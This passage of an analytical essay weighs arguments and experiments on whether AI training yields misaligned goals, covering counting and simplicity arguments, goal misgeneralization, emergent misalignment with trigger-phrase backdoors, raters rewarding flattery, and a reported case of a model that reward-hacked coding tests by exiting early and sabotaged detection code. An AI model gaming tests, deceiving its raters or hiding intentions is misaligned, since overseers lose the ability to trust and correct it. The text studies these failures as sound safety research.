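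The same commenter suggested counting the predictions inside a single trained network. To do well, a network has to predict many long-run outcomes, but it needs only one prediction that closely tracks reward. A goal that formed around one of these predictions at random would therefore probably concern the long run. This argument has the advantage of counting things that training actually produces. But gradient descent doesn't attach goals to predictions at random. It strengthens whatever improved the score, and a prediction that tracks reward is well suited to improving it. The commenter thought none of the counting arguments were solid, though he found the intuition behind them at least somewhat reasonable.

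### Compression and general-purpose search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Belrose and Pope had basically refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument. He thought a better version relies on compression, where a network does the same job with fewer parameters.

Suppose, for example, that a network has to perform a thousand tasks, and a separate solution for each would use 10,000 parameters, or 10 million in all. A general method of search might use 500,000 parameters, plus 100 to describe each task, for a total of 600,000. The other 9.4 million could then take almost any value without harming the network's performance. Many more parameter settings would therefore contain the general method than the full set of separate solutions, even if the method and the set each count as a single algorithm. Wentworth cites singular learning theory, a mathematical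 theory of how this sort of freedom affects what a network learns.

Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean the ability to take a description of any problem from a fairly broad class and solve it. People do this by breaking a new problem into smaller ones and solving those in the same way. A system that works like this needs a place to store the current problem, which is close to the separate goal slot that Belrose and Pope reject. Wentworth expects such slots to appear for the same reasons that large networks generalise.

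Belrose found this confused. She wanted a rigorous definition of search, and she suspected that networks either don't perform search or learn only harmless kinds. Another commenter asked whether singular learning theory supports general-purpose search. Wentworth conceded that nobody yet understands search or the biases of neural networks well enough to formalize the argument. He also doubted, with low confidence, that internal search would save parameters in the architectures of the time, which was one reason he expected most of the danger to come from quite different ones.

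Even if Wentworth is right, his argument mostly explains why a capable system would have a general ability to pursue goals. An assistant could compress its knowledge of travel into a very good search method and still use it to find the cheapest trip the company would accept. To get from his argument to the misalignment premise, we also need to know which goals training gives the system.

### Whether counting and simplicity are the same argument

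Steven Byrnes argued that counting programs amounts to the same thing as favouring simple ones. Suppose every program is 30 bits long. A program that needs 10 of those bits leaves 20 free, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions of it. One that needs 20 bits has 2^10, or 1,024, versions. The simpler program is therefore 1,024 times as common, and weighting the two by simplicity, at 2^-10 and 2^-20, gives the same ratio.

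Byrnes applies this to the goal slot. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". If nothing fills in the rest, the goal will be whatever random bits follow, which might stand for aardvarks or an abacus. Comparing a long list of odd goals with a single good one is the same as comparing a short specification with a longer one.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion about goals holds only if any goal will do. The program that memorised sums was free to answer unseen problems in any way, but it gained nothing from this because it still had to store 992 answers. A schemer doesn't have that burden, since nearly any goal can lead it to behave well in training. Byrnes therefore writes that every goal is compatible with the problems a system solves in training.

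This isn't true of a system that doesn't scheme. If an assistant cares only about aardvarks and makes no plans to fool its developers, it won't book cheap trips, and training will change it. Without scheming, only goals closely tied to good bookings remain, such as low fares or the manager's approval. There are few enough of them that the weight of each one matters. The argument from problem-solving was supposed to work for ordinary misaligned systems too, so a defender who relies on Byrnes's empty slot has brought back the assumption that the system schemes, which the argument was meant to avoid.

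Byrnes accepts something close to this. He says that counting arguments would be negligible evidence of disaster if there were no real possibility that a system that understands its situation would scheme. But he is discussing powerful AI, and he thinks anyone who assumes such a system exists has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so it no longer matters that good deceivers are rare among random networks. He adds that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. This is some evidence against scheming if training favours fast programs, though he thinks it might be infinitesimal. The critic he was answering replied that they had been tacitly assuming that training does favour fast programs.

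Carlsmith prefers to keep counting and simplicity apart. He warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so some people would call it simpler. But calling it simpler in this sense can't explain why it is probable. Belrose and Pope raise the same problem. If "simpler" just means "more likely", saying that training favours misaligned goals because they are simpler only repeats the claim that training favours them.

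The claim becomes informative when simplicity has an independent measure, such as the length of a program, but that length depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because any language can imitate another using a fixed preamble, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. Carlsmith isn't sure when such constants matter. They matter a lot in the example of the thousand goals, because a language with a short word for "acceptable to the company" could shorten the description of the intended goal by 10 bits. If every goal otherwise took 20 bits, this would raise the intended goal's chance from 0.1 to 51 per cent.

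### How much simplicity is worth

Another way to measure simplicity is to count the parameters a network uses. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a model with a trillion parameters. If the model uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer with a very simple goal could save at most about that many by leaving honesty out of its goal, or a millionth of the model's total.

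The real saving should be much smaller, since a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. The only saving comes from making one known concept rather than another into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take longer to learn, but once a person knows both, pursuing it doesn't obviously take more parameters. If a model has 2^50 concepts, it can give each a 50-bit label. With one parameter per bit, choosing a more complicated goal would take at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

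Carlsmith concludes that any advantage of this kind is plausibly very small. With weights of 2^-k, however, a 50-bit difference makes one goal about 10^15 times as likely as another. How much a 50-bit difference matters therefore depends on why training favours simplicity.

Carlsmith finds one explanation most convincing: a simple algorithm frees parameters for other work that improves the score. Fifty extra parameters in a trillion would hardly improve anything. But if training resembles drawing parameter settings at random until one fits the data, each bit that must take a particular value halves the number of suitable settings, so 50 bits are decisive. Carlsmith mentions Mingard's 2021 finding that random parameters put more probability on simple functions, though he says he hasn't investigated it in depth. This evidence is about functions, and a further step would be needed to show that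 a goal with a shorter label gets the same advantage.

A very strong preference for simple goals also leads to the odd prediction that training could produce a goal unrelated to anything it rewarded. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal a model can have. If training picks the simplest goal regardless of how the model developed, it should produce a hydrogen maximiser even when developers only ever rewarded the model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that the usual stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to their training. Prominence in training may make a goal simpler to adopt, but this would help the intended goal as well as its rivals, because the intended goal is usually prominent too.

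Comparing only the goals also leaves out the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith says this reasoning could take parameters of its own, which might easily outweigh a saving of 50 parameters. The assistant that hides a discount code needs less of this reasoning, because it only has to foresee how its manager will react to a summary.

### Every reasonable measure

A later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay was about whether counting goals still matters once people weight them. A critic gave the example of a biased coin landing heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is between about 57 and 63 per cent. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter, because the flips have made most of them very unlikely. The critic thought it confusing to call such reasoning a counting argument.

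A defender replied that one can count possibilities and multiply by their relative probabilities. This sometimes describes the example of the thousand goals fairly. When the intended goal takes 10 bits and the rivals 20, the rivals get nearly half the probability only because there are 999 of them. When one rival takes 5 bits, it gets nearly all the probability, and the number of other rivals hardly matters. So the number of goals can matter, but we can't tell how much until we have the weights.

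The defender then restated "most goals are misaligned" as a claim that holds on every measure that seems reasonable or that people can define well, which avoids having to choose one. If the true measure is among the reasonable ones, and all of them give good goals a small share, then good goals are unlikely. This reasoning doesn't rely on the principle of indifference.

But somebody has to check that the reasonable measures agree. If the intended goal takes 10 bits and its rivals take 20, the standard simplicity weights give the intended goal a better than even chance. To rule that out, the defender needs a reason to think that intended goals are complicated compared with their rivals, which will depend on the goal. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others have elsewhere suggested that "minimise next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Here a defender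 of simplicity arguments seems to think that the developers' target does well on simplicity.

The critic thought experience with real networks gave less cause for alarm, and cited a game-playing agent that lost its wrong goal after its trainers varied a few per cent of its levels. The defender answered that, on any reasonable attempt to model the biases of neural networks, the unwanted ways of generalising vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The critic then asked why that argument doesn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and everything else deep learning does well. The defender's claim could be true of goals even if it is false of image classification, but he gave no calculation, and a model of those biases isn't reasonable if it also predicts that image classifiers fail.

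In a longer discussion of the same defence, a commenter on the May 2026 post about Bertrand's paradox argued that uncertainty about the right measure only moves the problem to the choice of measure, because there are many ways to spread probability over possible minds and almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objections as the original.

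The author is right if the claim is that most measures are pessimistic and so the true one probably is too. That argument counts measures the way the original argument counted goals, and dividing the measures up differently would change how many are pessimistic. But the commenter had a better argument, which was that a measure favours good goals only if somebody builds specific information into it. He imagined picking a goal for an idealised agent by drawing random bits, with shorter goals more likely. He would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the agent would not devote itself to building anime cat-girls, since nothing in the procedure specifies them, and the same is true of human happiness.

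The author mostly accepted this about cat-girls but questioned whether there is one correct way to encode values, so the commenter offered an example closer to real AI, an enormous neural network. Some of the possible settings of its parameters make it superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those make it friendly. The author thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but still a poor guide to what training will produce.

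The commenter's point about specific information seems correct, but training puts such information into a network, and text written by people contains an enormous amount of it about human happiness. We still need to know whether that information shapes the network's goals or only its knowledge. The commenter gave what he described as the first numbers that came into his head. He put the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999 for a random network, about 20 per cent for one built from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training.

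If those numbers are even roughly what he believes, the count has almost no influence on his final estimate. It could have started at 1 in 10^99, and the result would still depend on what he thinks training does. He says himself that counting arguments tell us something, but that almost all the work is finding out how the details of training change the initial distribution.

The author would not assign a starting probability of 50 per cent, or any other precise figure, and said people can't properly express this kind of uncertainty in numbers. The commenter tried to get a number from him by proposing a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The author admitted that the bets he would take imply some probabilities, but accepting this one would show only that he puts the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. He also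 accepted that counting possible goals is some evidence, and said it should change people's views less the further it is from how developers train these systems.

His main reply was an analogy with evolution. He supposes that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Somebody who knew only this would expect intelligent animals to have no legs. But evolution doesn't draw DNA at random, and legs turned out to be common. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares counting arguments to those of creationists, who calculate that working proteins are a tiny fraction of possible ones and conclude that they couldn't have arisen by chance.

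The example shows that selection can make a rare trait common, but it gives no reason to expect this of any particular trait. The author claims only that nobody knows how hard it would be to create a selection process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill us. Legs spread because animals with better ones left more offspring. Honesty about the discount code would spread the same way only if an assistant that reports the code scored better than one that hides it. But the company scores the assistant on the price of the trip and the manager's approval, and both may favour hiding the code.

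## Whether many goals fitting the same training is enough

Sometimes the company's scores don't favour either kind of assistant, as when no improper discount code appears in training. This is underdetermination, where several goals would produce the same behaviour in training. A defender of the misalignment premise can start from this fact about training. Developers can score only what a system does, so the scores can't separate two goals that lead to the same outputs.

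### What the scores leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares think the barn-painting AI in If Anyone Builds It would most likely end up with a mixture of many preferences, any of which could have led it to paint the barn red. If the owner then wants a fence painted grey, an AI that likes bright colours has a reason to resist, while one that likes approving looks will do it gladly. One that likes smooth arm movements may not care whether the brush has paint on it. Any of these AIs could have painted the barn red, so the owner can't tell from the barn which one he has.

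Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI's friendly behaviour as a balance among many inner forces. They expect that balance to shift when the AI's intelligence or surroundings change, much as people now eat very differently from their distant ancestors.

If Anyone Builds It also has a page on proxies, with an example closer to the travel assistant. A chatbot's training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well. If Anyone Builds It says that today's chatbots have in practice learned the second, and points to models that flatter users even when the flattery feeds a psychosis. It compares this with the human taste for junk food. Sweet food was usually nourishing for our ancestors, and it was easier for genes to connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of nutrition.

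These two examples support different conclusions. The barn example gives an open-ended list of motives the painter might have, with no indication of which is likely, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares consider two possible motives for the chatbot and explain why training would reach the worse one. Someone could accept their account of flattery and still think the barn example shows very little about what training usually produces.

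### Barnett and Gillen's chain

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the fullest version of the defence in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They start from the premise that people will want AI to do research on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project beforehand, so people have to specify it by its outcome. The obstacles will be new and varied, so an AI that succeeds must be able to devise new strategies that still lead to the outcome. Its behaviour will therefore look like the pursuit of goals. It will also have to learn new facts and skills along the way, often without a human choosing what it learns, so it will keep changing after its developers have finished training it.

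The argument so far is about ability. It supports the claim that a capable system will find deceptive strategies when they help. The premise that the system is misaligned comes from the last step, where Barnett and Gillen argue that training based on feedback about a system's outputs, which they call behavioural training, specifies goals very imprecisely.

They support this by listing ways training can leave an AI's goal undetermined. In one, an AI learns to solve puzzles and discovers it can hack the program that checks its solutions. Its developers penalise the hacking, hoping the AI will stop wanting to hack, but the penalty might instead give it a false belief, such as that hacking never works. The AI then behaves perfectly until it learns that the belief is false. In another, developers want an AI to make money legally and ethically. They penalise it when it tries to steal, and it ends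 up with the goal of making money plus a separate mechanism that rejects actions resembling theft. It might later get round the mechanism by hiring other people to break the law.

An AI might also take its goal from what it reads. If it learned to solve whatever puzzle it received, then halfway through a long project it could mistake a stray passage of text for a new puzzle. Or it might come to value a means as an end. An AI that runs a factory does better if it has influence over the employees, so training could leave it with a slight liking for power over people. The liking would show only when a great deal of power became easy to get.

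The travel assistant could go wrong in most of these ways. Suppose the company does include improper codes in training and penalises the assistant for using them. The assistant might come to dislike improper codes, or it might come to believe that managers always find out about them. Either way, it would make the same bookings until it met a manager who never checks.

Each of these stories describes a mechanism that a developer could look for. Turning them into a prediction takes a further step. Barnett and Gillen say that the intended goals are "a small subset" of the goals a system might pursue after such training, and that training is therefore "exceedingly unlikely to nail down the goal we intended". They describe counting arguments in earlier work and say that theirs is similar, adding that they don't focus on inductive bias.

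### From a possible miss to a probable one

If more than one goal fits the training, the intended goal is not guaranteed, so a developer can't be sure from a clean training record that the model has it. But it doesn't follow that a wrong goal is likely, because that depends on how strongly the training method favours each goal that fits.

Training data also underdetermines what a system learns in every successful use of machine learning, including the network that learned to add from 992 sums. So underdetermination alone is not enough to distinguish training that works from training that fails.

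Barnett and Gillen might answer that their list does this, because a single failure is enough. If training can go wrong in five independent ways, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If each has a 2 per cent chance, it is under 10 per cent, and even with ten such failures it is only about 18 per cent. The length of the list matters less than these probabilities, which nobody has measured. The length also depends on how finely someone divides the failures. Splitting one failure into two and assigning 20 per cent to each part raises the total, even though the training is the same.

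The failures may not be independent either. An assistant that has firmly learned to care about what the company would accept may avoid all five. Some of the failures also don't help predict deception, since an assistant that mistakes a stray sentence for an instruction may book the wrong hotel and have no reason to hide it.

Barnett and Gillen make a better point about new situations, which is that nothing in particular pushes a system's goal closer to the intended one as the system learns more and takes on harder problems. Developers can correct a booking assistant every day, but a system doing research that nobody has done before will face situations very different from any they scored. This is a reason to distrust a good record in training, but to expect a bad goal, one also needs to know whether goals tend to drift and in which directions.

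Yudkowsky and Soares make the count explicit in a discussion of friendly chatbots on another page of *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most possible goals related to role-playing turn out badly when an AI pursues them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. (This is Matthew Barnett, who made the argument about GPT-4, not Peter Barnett.) Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, and one could say that most of them aren't generous. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

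They are right about the inference. But we can dismiss the poisoning because we have long experience of colleagues bringing cookies, and the cookies are hardly ever poisoned. We can use that experience to judge how likely each motive is, which we can't do from a list of possible motives alone, and we have much less experience of capable AI. Poisoning is also an unusually unlikely alternative to generosity. Many people bring cookies partly because they want to be liked, a common motive that is close to generosity and fits the same behaviour. The assistant that wants its manager's approval is much more like these people than like the poisoner.

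### One case of a missed target

Defenders of these arguments often cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but it produced intelligent creatures who mostly want other things. If that is what happens when a blind process shapes a mind by its results, defenders have evidence about how such processes turn out and don't need to count goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sperm and egg banks, which offered people the chance to have hundreds of offspring. People did not rush to use them, though they do queue for video games. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll about a shady superbeing who offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year, each with one of your chromosomes. Because people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9 per cent refused.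 At a price of $10,000, only 30 per cent said they would accept.

They advise against taking the polls too seriously, since the respondents weren't a representative sample and some may have distrusted the superbeing. About half also said yes to the one-dollar offer, and some of them may have had other reasons, such as thinking their genes would make the children healthier. But it's clear even without a poll that people don't organise their lives around spreading their genes.

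Whether this supplies a measure is a separate question. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says he keeps bringing up evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. That is a fair reason to take evolution seriously, but it also means we have only one case.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a few cases, estimates the chance of another miss as (misses + 1) / (cases + 2). One miss in one case gives 2/3. But the rule initially assumes that every possible rate of missing is equally likely, so it brings back the principle of indifference. The estimate also depends on what counts as a case. If the breeding of tame dogs is a second case and a success, the estimate falls to 1/2. A single example can't show how much weight gradient descent gives to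 good goals, but it does refute the claim that strong and prolonged selection for a result must produce a mind that wants the result.

Carlsmith also points out that natural selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty early in training.

### Genes and parameters

Barnett and colleagues' more basic objection is that natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to training a procedure that then trains a network. That network would unsurprisingly have quirks nobody could predict from the original aim, but we can learn little from this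 about training a network directly.

They think learning within a human life is the better comparison. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. In such cases, they say, you do get what you train for. But medieval Europe condemned interest, and some of its merchants became skilled at writing contracts that disguised it. A defender of the argument from problem-solving could cite this as a strong example of people learning a rule well and working around it.

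Quintin Pope had made a similar reply to Yudkowsky's favourite example of ice cream. According to a summary of his argument in the discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not select against wanting it. AI developers can penalise a system for behaviour they don't want, but only if they see it. One critic of the genome reply made the related point that what matters is how a system behaves in conditions unlike those that shaped it, and finer control during training doesn't settle this.

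Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but argue that it counts against the optimists. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the genome's small size helped to make people honest. Natural selection strongly favoured simple solutions because it had to fit everything into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. Their genes couldn't hold a complete guide to lying, and making people real friends was a simple way to make them look like friends. Gradient descent, which "casts a far, far wider net", can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it depends less on that shortcut.

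This is the right kind of answer because it concerns what a particular method favours. It explains why a network might learn when honesty is useful instead of learning to be honest. But it also weakens the analogy it is meant to protect. If evolution and gradient descent differ so much that human honesty is weak evidence about AI, then the human failure to care about genes may be weak evidence too. A method that can reach a wider range of solutions can also reach more good ones along with the bad, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent still has some bias towards simpler solutions.

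### What breeders get

Paul Christiano thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests animal breeding as a better one. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least up to the present limits of human ability. He adds that if the cleverest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond those limits.

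In the same list, Christiano agrees that an AI above some level of ability would do well in training under a very wide range of motives, because doing well preserves its influence. But he draws "a different and much more tentative conclusion" from breeding than Yudkowsky draws from evolution.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a later post, applies the idea to dogs. Over about ten thousand years beside humans, dogs developed lower stress hormone levels than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression. The post also warns that superintelligent dogs might not build a world we would like, since they could replace us with superhumanly good owners who played with them more.

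The post also argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter on each batch of examples. A dog's genome also has no room for a concept like "what people would want from an ideal companion", which a language model can describe fairly well.

A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, answered the breeding reply in an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to see and left them conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision. The staff member argued that selection controls the features that somebody checks, while others can vary freely. Breeders got the faces they wanted in bulldogs and pugs, but the dogs also had breathing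 problems. The staff member added that breeders start with a dog, whose nature they already know well, whereas an AI can vary in many more ways.

The tiger is a good answer to anyone who thinks that breeding for friendliness produces friendliness in every respect. If the company scores the price and the summary, its managers can't see the source of the discount, just as a tiger's prey can't see that its coat is orange. But the coat isn't a random draw from all possible colours. It depends on what tigers hunt and what their prey can see. A critic in the same discussion made a similar point about neural networks, arguing that they favour simple functions that fit the data, so the danger is that developers don't know which data would imply the behaviour they want. That danger is serious, but it is different from getting an arbitrary mind. Another participant replied that several simple functions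 may still fit, including some that would look strange to us. The only way to find out which goals systems learn is to train them in a situation where more than one fits.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

In the best-known early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, and became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

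"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent learned something close to "go right". Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in a few per cent of levels was enough to remove most of the problem. Even 2 per cent of 100,000 levels would be 2,000 levels in which running right failed to bring a reward.

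They found similar results in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In a game with keys and chests, which Thorstad also mentions, there were more chests than keys during training, so every key was useful. When keys became plentiful, the agent gathered more than it could use.

In each case the wrong goal was easy to describe and closely tied to the reward. None of the agents learned an unrelated goal that happened to produce good play. The researchers had designed the games so that an obvious wrong goal also fitted the training, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. The networks were also small and trained from scratch. A position on the screen was easier for them to learn than the idea of a coin, which may not be true of a model that has already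 learned what coins are.

A follow-up by Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, is more favourable to the pessimists. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version. They traced the preference to particular colour channels in the image, and found that agents with identical training could have different preferences if their parameters started from different random values. Developers who repeated the same training might therefore get an agent with a different goal. But the agents' preferences differed only among a handful of visual features, all of which picked out the right object in training.

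### From faulty code to general malice

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer finding about models that have already learned from human text. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

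At least two lessons fitted the examples. The model could have learned only to write insecure code, or it could have learned to act like someone who means harm. It moved some way towards the second. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class on computer security, training on the same code produced no general misalignment, so the model seems to have responded to what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

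"Emergent Misalignment" also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. That version gave hostile answers to other questions only when the phrase was present, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have thought it safe.

Researchers later found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on poor medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The same group found that different data sets changed the models internally in much the same way. When they identified a direction in one model's internal activity that was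 associated with misaligned answers and removed it from versions trained on different bad advice, those versions behaved much better.

Researchers at OpenAI reached a compatible result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that an internal pattern they associated with a toxic character largely controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model.

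Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) then compared the two lessons directly, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. A model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved otherwise, but to get this result they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general lesson fitted the training examples better and was more stable when they disturbed the model's parameters. This comparison measures the inductive bias between two solutions that both fit, which underdetermination leaves out. They also report that experts surveyed before the result was public failed to predict it.

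### A draw or a choice

In the experiments, different models and different kinds of bad advice led to much the same villainous character, one familiar from human writing. This gives little support to the picture of training as a draw from a vast set of goals, in which a model trained on faulty code might have ended up wanting almost anything compatible with writing faulty code. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some variation of this kind with colours, but the later work on language models found a good deal of regularity.

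Observed misbehaviour outside these experiments looks similar. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler, as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. Carlsmith also finds that models have so far mostly misbehaved for reasons people can recognise, though he thinks this could change fast and finds some models' recorded reasoning creepily strange. He adds that anyone who draws lessons from models' bad behaviour should also draw them from their good behaviour, and that models often behave well in situations their training didn't cover.

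The rival goals could still be dangerous. As a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay noted, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous without being alien. A choice among a few simple goals can also be worse than a random one if training reliably produces the wrong goal. CoinRun agents tended to move right because that was easier to learn, and they would have done so no matter how few other goals there were.

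The expert survey should make both sides cautious, because a result that researchers can reproduce in many models can still surprise the people who know the field best. Emergent misalignment began with bad examples, so it doesn't show that good examples produce bad goals. If models tend to learn the general character behind the examples, an assistant that saw honest summaries throughout its training may become honest more broadly. But if managers gave higher marks to summaries that left out awkward facts, the same tendency could make the assistant less honest in other tasks too.

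There may therefore be only three or four serious candidates for the travel assistant's goal, such as the cheapest acceptable trip, the cheapest trip by any means and the manager's approval. A defender of the misalignment premise who accepts this can no longer support it by pointing to other goals that would have fitted the training. She has to explain which candidate the company's training favours and why an assistant with that goal would have something to hide.

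## Defences that name a particular conflict

Two defences offer an explanation of this kind, and neither depends on how many goals are possible. According to the first, a specific rival to the intended goal earns a higher score in training. Developers also train systems both to get results and to respect limits on how they get them, and according to the second defence, these demands conflict.

### A rival that scores better

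Suppose managers mark 100 of the travel assistant's answers about fares, giving a point for each one they think is right. They judge 95 correctly, but on the other five they wrongly believe that the cheapest tickets are refundable. An assistant that knows the rules and states them honestly gets 95 points, while one that says whatever the managers will approve gets 100, so training favours seeking approval.

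Adding a million other possible goals that would score 60 would not change this comparison. The company could also check the comparison by finding out what its managers get wrong. The example connects misalignment directly to deception, because the approval-seeker earns its extra five points by telling the managers something it knows is false.

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) makes this argument about an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that training based largely on human feedback is enough to build one, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. By the end of training, Alex understands its trainers very well, including their mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she suggests, Alex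 would have received more reward for lying about whether the earth moves round the sun than for telling the truth.

Cotra calls the winning strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its trainers, and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that earns more reward. This describes behaviour and leaves the motive open. A model could play the game with reward as its goal, or with some other goal that a good record would help it achieve.

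Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, state the more general rule that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Raters who regularly reward false beliefs could therefore teach a system to be as convincing as possible, since this earns more reward than telling the truth. A system could also come to care about the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. The rule also covers goals that are correlated with reward by accident, such as reaching the right-hand wall in CoinRun, but these earn only as much reward as the intended goal. The argument about rater error is stronger because the intended goal earns less reward than being convincing.

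Some of the evidence Ngo and colleagues cite comes from simple systems, such as a simulated claw that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the ball. Their March 2025 revision adds a 2024 experiment by Wen and others, in which more training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct.

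Rater error doesn't always create a gap, though. If the managers' five mistakes were random, no assistant could foresee them, and one that sought approval would do no better than an honest one. An assistant that could foresee two of the five would get 97.

Full marks don't prove dishonesty either. An assistant that sincerely believed the cheapest tickets were refundable would also get 100 without being deceptive. But it would also buy cheap tickets for trips that might be cancelled, and the company would lose the money. If the score includes those losses, training favours an assistant that knows the truth about refunds but says something else.

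It's harder to rule out an assistant that has learned to give the approved answer about refunds and is honest about everything else. This assistant also deceives its managers, but it doesn't have the general goal of winning their approval. The score gap explains why training moves away from complete honesty, but not how far the change will spread.

### What models have learned from scores

Programming tasks have a similar gap, because they are often scored by automatic tests, which a model can sometimes pass without doing the work. Earning reward through a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported what happened when a model learned to reward hack on tasks from the company's own training.

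The researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat. They then trained it on real programming tasks they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that meant success, so that the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide bad intentions behind a friendly answer.

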